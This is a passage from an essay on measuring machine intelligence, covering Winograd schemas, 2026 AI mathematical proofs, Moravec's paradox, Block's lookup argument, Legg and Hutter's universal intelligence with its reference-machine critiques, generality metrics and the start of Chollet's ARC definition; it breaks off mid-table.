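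The 2022 verdict was about the language models of that period, and today's models can do far more. Another weakness of the test is that passing it does not distinguish a 2019 model trained specially on pronouns from a much more general system, since both could pass.

Some people had expected this. Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would solve it by brute force "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with enough resources could probably solve it. Craig Boutilier, an AI researcher, asked the designers whether they would be convinced that a system was intelligent if this was all it could do.

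The critics and the designers both relied on intuition, but about different questions. The designers asked what a person needs to know to resolve the pronoun, while the critics asked whether somebody could build a program that did nothing but resolve such pronouns. The critics' question was more useful because it was about the machines people would build for the test.

### Research mathematics and coffee mugs

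Research mathematics seems much more likely to require intelligence than playing chess or resolving pronouns. A proof of an open problem has to be new, it may need ideas from several fields, and there is no fixed set of moves to search through, as there was for Deep Blue. Until recently, few people would have doubted that anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was highly intelligent.

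On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude models. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he ran four separate checks on all of it and found no errors.

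Six weeks earlier OpenAI had published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing time. One of the OpenAI papers proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region where the real part is just below 1.

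The blogger djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that within a few months AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, had solved dozens of open problems. Only a few years earlier, people were mocking the leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

Leech and colleagues found that most of OpenAI's 372 results were general proofs and only 78, or 21%, were counterexamples. This makes it less likely that these systems succeed as Deep Blue did, by trying an enormous number of possibilities. That explanation would be most plausible for counterexamples, where a single strange object is enough to refute a general claim. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions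 "deeply creative". If a human colleague had spotted both uses, people would have taken it as a sign of intelligence.

The successes need to be weighed against the failures. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and fully solved roughly 6% of them, or about 63% of the 372 it published on. In an earlier test with stricter conditions, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026, gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each, and allowed no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. These rates are low, but specialists had tried many of these problems and failed. The two solutions are therefore better evidence of what a system can do at its best than the 66 failures are.

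The same kind of model can still fail much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

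The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed every time, over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is unavoidable, since a system that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But a person who could count mugs in one picture would rarely fail on a nearly identical one. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less on vision than on text.

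These scores exaggerate how bad the models are at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. This is a reasonable way to find weak spots, but not to measure how common they are.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice how much processing it takes. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find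 it hard because their brains are not well adapted to it.

If Moravec was right, the effort a task takes people is a bad guide to how much computation it needs. This would explain why people intuitively chose chess, which feels like hard thinking, as a test of intelligence and overlooked picking up a chess piece. Moravec's paradox is easy to overstate, though, because people remember surprising cases, such as a champion chess computer that can't hold a pawn, and ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers or hard for both. The paradox also gives no rule for choosing tests, although later designers have looked for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

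The proofs show that some AI systems can find new and deep arguments in many branches of mathematics, which is a far broader ability than playing chess. They don't show that a system can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, and counting mugs is a small but clear example of one it might get wrong. Almost any sighted person who can do research in number theory can also count mugs, so nobody thinks to check, but with a machine somebody has to check each ability separately.

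A system could fail to count the mugs in a photograph and still have general intelligence, as a blind mathematician would. Counting them correctly isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence either, since small children can do it.

### Moving the goalposts, or learning something

The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. AI researchers use the term "AI effect" for people's tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a program can do it. Researchers tend to complain about this because it means no success will ever count as intelligence.

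Somebody might drop a task after a machine has done it for either of two reasons. She may be moving the goalposts, rejecting the task *because* a machine succeeded, and would have rejected any other task too. Or she may have learned that the task was never a sufficient test. The two look the same from the outside, since in both cases she rejects a test she used to accept.

One way to tell them apart is to ask for a reason that doesn't mention the machine's success. Hofstadter gave one in 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't, because a program can bypass deep thinking, much as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. His reason was based on how the program worked, which anyone could look up, and on a way of playing that he had not thought possible.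 The programs' inability to do anything else also supported his view.

An objection to a test is also more credible if it was made before any program did well on it. Critics of the Winograd schemas raised their doubts about eight years before a program did well, so nobody can accuse them of changing their standard after it was met. For the same reason, a sceptic who wants to be taken seriously today should name a test in advance and state what result would change her mind. Boutilier had asked the Winograd designers, on the other side of the debate, for much the same commitment.

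By these standards, some reasons for discounting the 2026 proofs are better than others. Someone who used to regard mathematics as the highest form of human thought, and now claims it was only ever symbol manipulation, should explain what she has since learned about mathematics. Others can test the objection that the systems still fail at elementary visual tasks, but it may not last. The best models already get those questions right at least 96% of the time on a single try. If the next models always get them right, critics will have to withdraw the objection or find another failure.

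A third kind of reason concerns how the proofs were produced. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. Expert guidance makes it harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to the machine. Torres also notes that the computer checks establish that the Riemann proof is correct without explaining it. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A human mathematician who had found the proof could be expected to explain its main idea at a blackboard. If a system can't do this, that is a real gap, but a critic would need to ask the system for the main idea before concluding that it can't give one.

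Psychologists have found some evidence of a motive for moving the goalposts. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University report five studies with 5,111 participants in total. They first sorted human attributes into those people thought AI could share, such as using language or logic, and those people regarded as distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. Then they gave some participants an article about advances in AI and others an article about the remarkable attributes of trees.

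Both groups rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher than those who had read about trees did. Because an article can influence readers in many ways, Santoro and Monin ran further experiments. In one of them, according to Stanford's business school, participants were only told that AI was improving, and the result was the same.

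This was a randomised comparison in a large sample, so it is good evidence that news about AI changes what people say is essential to being human. But Santoro and Monin did not ask what counts as intelligent. Someone may come to see morality as more essential to being human and still believe that proving theorems takes great intelligence. To test the goalposts explanation directly, researchers could tell half the participants that a machine can now do some task, say nothing about machines to the other half, and ask both how much intelligence the task requires. Even if the first group gave lower ratings, they might have good reason to, as Hofstadter did.

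The effect may also have changed since 2023. An article about the studies from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) raises the questions of whether people who use these tools every day still feel threatened by them, and what will be left to call distinctively human if AI acquires more of the traits on the list.

### Block's argument against behavioural tests

Chess and the Winograd schemas were narrow tests. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no test of behaviour, however broad, can establish on its own whether a system is intelligent. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

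Block imagined a test that lasts an hour. The number of conversations that could be typed in that time is huge but finite. Suppose that a team of programmers writes down and stores every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next reply from it.

This machine is built to do as well in the conversation as an intelligent person would, but all it does is look things up. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that two systems could behave identically even if only one was intelligent, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system to produce it.

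The main reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a judge has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there are 1,000^30, or 10^90, possible conversations of 30 turns, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that passes must therefore work out its replies from a much smaller store of information. Defenders of the Turing test, such as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, argue that for machines of a realistic size, passing a long enough test is very good evidence of intelligence.

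Block had anticipated the point about size and didn't think it affected his conclusion, which was about what intelligence *is*. If a machine could behave perfectly without being intelligent, then intelligence can't simply consist in behaving that way, however impractical the machine. This seems right as far as it goes, but testing actual machines requires evidence rather than a definition, and for that purpose the point about size is strong. It isn't conclusive, because "more economical than a table" covers many methods, and some of them might be as unintelligent as looking things up. Block's argument also depends on an intuition about a machine that no one has ever encountered, so it will be less convincing to a reader who is unsure whether such an enormous table would be intelligent.

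How much the reply helps depends on the test. A table of answers to all 273 sentences in the standard Winograd set would fit on a few sheets of paper. Deep Blue's stored endings were a working version of Block's machine for a small part of chess, and they played that part perfectly. In contrast, no table could have held proofs for the open problems of 2026, because nobody had found them yet. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that much of an announced solution may already be in the literature, and that it can be hard to judge how much. Even so, a system that solves a problem by combining known results has to find the right combination, which takes more than looking up an answer.

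The mathematical results are therefore much better evidence than a score on published pronoun problems, because they are new and the system could not have stored the answers. But a system could still be very good at finding new proofs and bad at most other things people do.

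## A formal measure: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Competency lists, freelance projects, chess and pronoun problems all use tasks that somebody chose. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid this choice by including every task that a computer could set. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed the common features into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that statement mathematically.

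### From a sentence to a formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they could not assume that every machine understands instructions. Animal psychologists have the same problem and solve it by feeding the animal when it does the right thing.

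Their first example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so a good player always guesses one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

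Formally, an agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a similar rule for observations and rewards. Neither definition specifies what goes on inside the agent, so π could describe a neural network or a person pressing keys. Legg and Hutter would count even Block's lookup machine as intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments.

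They next needed a number for how well an agent does in a single environment. If the game never ends, rewards could add up to infinity. The standard solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and someone has to choose the factor. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence with no free parameter, so they admitted only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value V is the agent's expected total reward. Suppose the coin game gives half a point for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. An agent that always guesses one head has a value of 0.5, and one that always guesses two has a value of 0.25.

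Legg and Hutter formalized the "wide range of environments" as all the environments that a computer could simulate. These environments can involve chance, as long as a computer can work out the probabilities. They include chess, video games and, as far as physicists know, the real world.

### Why simple environments count for more

Since the environments can't all count equally, Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones. They appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An IQ test might ask which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. People who answer 10 are choosing the simplest rule, and the examiners mark them right. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure under which agents gain, on average, by reasoning this way.

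Good reasoning sometimes leads to a worse result, so it can only do better on average. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, a sensible player will always say yes. But if the man intends to shoot whoever says yes in round 13, a less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still want the sensible player to score higher overall.

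They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. Since the same program can be long in one programming language and short in another, K also depends on a reference machine, the universal computer, chosen in advance, on which one counts the length. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of an agent is then

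Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. In words, one takes the agent's value in each environment, multiplies it by that environment's weight, and adds up the results.

The simplicity of an environment is different from how easy it is for an agent. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complicated environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. It is easy, but it gets a tiny weight because a program for it would be long.

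No computer can calculate Υ. To find K, one would have to know which of the shorter programs eventually produce the environment and which run forever, and no general method exists for determining this. Legg and Hutter think this is acceptable in a definition and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes some fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. The comparison is fair, since engineers built systems that passed the Winograd schemas without the common sense they were meant to test. But people still can't check the formula by computing scores and seeing whether they make sense.

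### Checking the formula against sample agents

Legg and Hutter instead argued about which of several agents would score higher:

- **A random agent** scores low, because it misses every regularity in its environment.
- **Deep Blue** also scores very low. Chess has a small weight, and the program does nothing useful anywhere else.
- **A table-based learner** records the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It picks the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It beats both the random agent and Deep Blue, because most environments have some structure that it can use.
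- **A learner with a longer memory** keeps the same kind of table for the last two steps. It can succeed in an environment that pays only when the agent does something different from last time, which a one-step table can't represent.
- **A planner** adds up the next two expected rewards before choosing. In one environment, an agent at the foot of a playground slide earns a little by resting and nothing by climbing. Sliding down on the next step earns over five times as much as resting for two steps, but a learner that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

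AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It is theoretical because no computer could run it. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more probable. It revises these probabilities as it gains experience, considers all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Legg and Hutter remark that the higher scores for the longer memory and the planner are what "we would intuitively expect". They leave open how a human would score.

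This check would catch a badly wrong formula, such as one that ranked Deep Blue above a flexible learner, but it is a weak test of this one. The planner extends the longer-memory learner, which extends the table-based learner, so almost any average over a broad set of environments would probably rank them the same way. The argument for the order is also informal. A bigger table takes longer to fill, so in an environment where only the last step matters, the learner with the longer memory could easily do worse for a while. AIXI comes first by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering that Hutter had built to match AIXI.

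### What happens when the reference machine changes

Suppose there are only three environments: pressing the same button repeatedly, finding the way out of a small maze, and playing chess. Their shortest programs on some reference machine are 2, 5 and 10 bits long, though real ones would be much longer. A specialist agent scores 1 at chess and 0 at the other two, while a generalist scores 0.5 at all three. A second reference machine has a very short built-in command for chess but needs a longer program for the button, so chess takes 2 bits and the button takes 10.

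| Environment | Length on first machine | Weight | Length on second machine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 | 0.250 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Maze | 5 | 0.031 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.250 |

On the first machine, the specialist scores about 0.001 and the generalist scores half the total weight, or about 0.141. On the second machine, the generalist still scores 0.141 but the specialist scores 0.25, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

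Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. A theorem limits how much K can change. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it is first given a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K, whatever the program. They expected the translator to be short for reasonable machines. But even a small change in length can change the weight by a large factor. In the example, the program for chess becomes 8 bits shorter, which multiplies chess's weight by 2⁸, or 256.

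Legg and Hutter thought that switching between simple reference machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, and that natural choices of machine would not much affect the ranking of their simple agents. In the same list of the measure's properties, they wrote that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". It is hard to see how the measure can depend on the choice of machine, even slightly, without depending on subjective criteria, unless something other than taste determines that choice.

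The choice of machine matters much less when the aim is only to predict. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, on which AIXI builds, uses the same weights to predict the next item in a sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the choice is a problem only for short sequences, because accumulating data overwhelm the initial weights. In an intelligence score, however, the weights in Υ stay fixed no matter how much data is collected about the agent.

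### Heaven, hell and dogma

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how bad the problem can get, using a slightly broader version of the measure in which every score lies between 0 and 1. Their constructions depend on the fact that a set of weights qualifies as universal if every computable environment has some positive weight and the total is at most 1. So one can take any universal set of weights, shrink them all, and give almost all the weight to a single environment of one's choice.

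In one possible environment, the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and another leads to "hell", where it is 0 forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, any agent that reaches heaven scores above 0.999 and any agent that reaches hell scores below 0.001. The measure still formally covers all computable environments, but the score depends almost entirely on one arbitrary action.

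An examiner can use this trick against AIXI by working out which action it would take first, then giving nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with any other action scores close to 1.

AIXI can also fail if the examiner's weights stay the same but AIXI's own weights are strange. Leike and Hutter call their example the dogmatic prior. They pick any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, then define an environment that seems normal as long as the agent obeys the rule. If the agent disobeys, the environment sends it to hell, where it never gets any reward. The prior gives this environment a large weight. An obedient agent never finds out whether the threat is real, because the threatening environment looks the same as the normal ones until the agent disobeys.

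With one setting of their construction, AIXI gives the threat a probability of about 91%. Even if disobedience earned the maximum reward whenever the threat was empty, the expected reward for disobeying would be only about 0.09. AIXI will therefore keep obeying as long as the expected reward for obeying is above 0.1. If the rule is to predict binary digits by a method that gets every third one right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, less often than if it guessed by tossing a coin.

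Three results follow. An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary measure, because the rule it follows may be terrible. An ordinary AIXI can score close to the minimum on a rigged measure. Every computable rule of behaviour, even "do nothing", scores close to the highest achievable score on some measure. This last result holds because AIXI always has the top score on the measure defined by its own machine, so a rule that a dogmatic AIXI follows must score nearly as well there.

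Any ranking of agents across all computable environments depends on the weights given to those environments. Wang's point that one can sometimes compare systems without measuring them suggests doing without weights and ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this never works here. Whenever two agents behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, there is an environment that leads up to the point where their actions differ, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other.

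They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". They proved that bad reference machines exist, but did not show that an ordinary programming language would produce absurd rankings. Their results do show that the choice of reference machine can matter a great deal.

### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that nobody would use such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. One machine they build, on which all agents with a lifetime of *m* steps score the same, is odd in that it has no program shorter than *m* bits. It scrambles the agent's actions so that, on average, they make no difference to what happens.

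Excluding bad machines in general requires a definition of "natural" that doesn't just list the machines people dislike. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one, starting from the idea that a natural machine should be easy for other machines to simulate. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely when the translator is short, and looked for the long-run share of time spent at each machine. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable set of shares exists.

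One could also require short translators to and from some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and the requirement might not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the rule the agent must obey, but that description is short for a rule like "do nothing".

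Later proposals have not settled the question. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike still asks what other properties a natural machine should have. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests symmetry as a candidate and describes intrinsically desirable properties as elusive. A symmetric measure can put an agent that acts at random exactly in the middle of the scale. If every environment had the same weight as its mirror image, with high and low rewards exchanged, the heaven-and-hell trick would cancel out. Symmetry would not determine how much chess should count compared with mazes.

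*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message becomes the volume of the smallest physical machine that could compute it. Everyone would then share the same reference machine, but the smallest volume seems no easier to find than the shortest program. The paper also reports that Solomonoff had found an objective reference machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary part of the theory. That view is reasonable for a theory of what one person should believe, since people start with different knowledge, but it is less attractive for a measure meant to settle disagreements about which machine is more intelligent.

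For now, people reject the dogmatic machine mainly because it gives the highest score to an agent that does nothing, and they are sure that such an agent is not intelligent. This reasoning is sensible, but it uses intuitions about particular agents to choose the formula.

### A version that runs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a test that a computer can run. For the reference machine, they used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They generated programs at random and treated each one as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so a plain average of an agent's rewards already includes the weights. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in one cycle, so they didn't need to know whether it would ever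 stop. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that random behaviour scores zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as they expected. From worst to best, these were a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes, three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its more complicated model of the world takes longer to learn. Whether the ranking matched intuition thus depended on the length of the test, a choice that Legg and Hutter's definition was meant to avoid.

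Legg and Veness expected the choice of language to matter, because environments with shorter programs count for more. A language like Lisp, which is good at handling lists, would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one like Prolog, which works with logical rules, would give more weight to rule-based environments. When they varied some details of BF, such as the number of different symbols, the results stayed qualitatively the same. They were encouraged that BF was the first and only reference machine they had tried.

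That is some evidence that a simple machine, chosen without much thought, gives sensible results. If nearly all machines produced nonsense, a first attempt would probably have failed. But the changes to BF were small, and the agents again ranged from crude to sophisticated. A harder test would compare agents with different strengths, such as one good at lists and one good at rules, on both a Lisp-like and a Prolog-like machine. If the agents' ranking reversed between the two machines, nobody could say which ranking was correct. Legg and Veness note that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

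### Do simple environments count for too much?

Another objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a machine. Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100, but argues that an agent's score depends almost completely on the rest. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), so an agent could learn to perform perfectly in it without visibly changing its score.

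This is true of any one complex environment, but less clearly true of all of them together, because the number of environments at each length grows almost as fast as the weight of each one falls. In Legg and Veness's sample, programs of 20 symbols or more had a significant share of the total weight. But almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five did not produce interesting environments. Much of a score therefore comes from tasks that few people would put in an intelligence test, and any one task that people care about, such as keeping a firm's accounts, has almost no effect on the score.

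The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, question the reason for favouring simplicity. They find the word vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. Legg and Hutter can answer the charge of vagueness, since K is exact once the machine is fixed. They can also say that nearly all environments must get tiny weights if the total is to be finite, but that doesn't justify basing the weights on simplicity. The usual defence is that preferring simple hypotheses is rational. Many scientists accept this as a principle, but nobody has derived it from a theory of intelligence.

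Weighting all environments equally would not help, because the "no free lunch" theorems state that all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied, correctly, that they do not weight environments equally. Differences in intelligence therefore appear in their measure only because some environments count for more than others.

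Alexander's alternative has no numerical weights. He treats environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. With infinitely many voters, there are fair ways to combine the votes without letting any one environment dictate the result. They require a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that determines which sets of voters win. Different ultrafilters can elect different agents, so the result still depends on which one is chosen. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can explicitly construct one.

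### Measuring difficulty and generality instead

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, starts from task difficulty. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each, while the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The first looks more general, but the fifth task may have been much harder than the rest. An agent with limited resources can't do everything, so he proposes calling it general if it can do all tasks *up to some level of difficulty*.

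*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) turns this into two numbers, capability and generality. If ψ(h) is an agent's average performance on tasks of difficulty h, the agent's capability Ψ is the area under the curve of ψ. Its generality is 1 divided by the spread, √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the area under the curve of h · ψ(h).

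Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond. Its capability is 10 and M is 50, so the spread is √(100 − 100) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 20. Its capability is also 10, but M is 100, so the spread is √(200 − 100) = 10 and its generality is 0.1. The second agent is presumably good at some kinds of task and bad at others, and its lower generality reflects this without anyone having to sort the tasks into kinds.

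It worked as intended on a test that involved finding the missing letter in a series. Two simple programs that look for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people who took the test. They solved some hard series that followed such a pattern and failed easy ones that didn't. Since capability counts each stretch of the difficulty scale equally, it also gives very easy tasks no extra weight.

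Someone still has to define difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured the difficulty of the letter series with a relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. For 419 programs that sort irises into three species, they tried two definitions. One counts how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to a different species, and the other counts how many tests a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The most general program and the most capable program both changed with the definition. Rescaling difficulty, for example by taking logarithms, also changes the capability scores. These choices are visible, and people can argue about whether a flower is hard to classify more easily than about which universal computer is natural. But the scores still depend on these choices, just as Υ depends on the reference machine.

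### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In January 2026, *The Relativity of AGI* turned the dependence into a general theorem. It defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of each task, a performance measure, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. It argues that without the distribution, "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning.

The proof needs only one system and two tasks, one that the system does well and one that it does badly, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The system qualifies as general if all the probability is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. A related theorem shows that the only score a system is guaranteed under every distribution is its score on its worst task. No human is general by that standard either, since everyone does very badly at some task.

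The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose its status. The proof doesn't support this. If the rules allow a system to fail 5% of tasks, the proof requires moving more than 5% of the probability onto a task that the system fails. A system that initially failed only 1% would keep its status after any change of up to 4%. The claim does hold for a system that already fails exactly 5%.

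The main theorem is correct, and it shows that anyone claiming AGI has to specify a task distribution, which Huang and Brockman did not do when they announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived. But the theorem does not make every distribution equally good. A distribution with a single task is as artificial as a measure that rewards doing nothing, and nobody would offer either as a test of general ability. Universal intelligence specifies a distribution once the reference machine is fixed, and a critic can then object to particular weights. Settling that dispute would require a reason to prefer one distribution to another, which the theorem does not provide.

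## A definition with hand-made tasks: Chollet and ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that any measure of intelligence has to start from a chosen set of tasks, which he calls its scope. He chose tasks that matter to people. He argued that Legg and Hutter were mistaken in trying to put every possible agent on a single scale.

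Chollet pointed out that human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few towns by eye, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest town. They also handle shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

The same paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. Because the definition and the test have the same author, they are a good case for studying how far a definition can determine the tasks.

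### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet mainly objects to tests of skill because developers can "buy" a high score, either by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. Something like Block's lookup machine could play a video game very well by storing millions of situations, each with a good action, and copying the action from the most similar one. It would be useless at any other game. We can infer that a person who plays well is good at learning, because she must have learned to play, but we can't infer this about the machine. Chollet thinks this explains the AI effect better than moving goalposts does.

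He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

To make this formal, Chollet separates the intelligent system from the program it produces. During training, the system responds to situations from a task and gets feedback. It then produces a fixed program, and the evaluation measures how well that program handles new situations. The formula needs three quantities for each task:

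- Generalization difficulty (GD) is how much of the solution is still missing after one takes into account the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training situations.
- Priors (P) are the share of the solution's information that the system has at the start.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In the training data, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. Legg and Hutter designed their measure so that preferring the simplest rule works well on average. In Chollet's measure, a task where the simplest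 rule is good enough has a generalization difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the score.

He measures all three with H, the length of the shortest program that produces something, which is the same idea as Legg and Hutter's K. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, R is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and A₀ is the system at the start, then

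GD = H(S | R, A₀) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | A₀)] / H(S).

For E, one adds up how much the data at each training step could shorten the missing part of S, and again divides by H(S). The intelligence of the system is then

I = average over tasks in the scope of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

Here θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of C. A system that learns the task half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

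Suppose that three systems always learn a task to the required level, and that ω and θ are both 1:

| Learner | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
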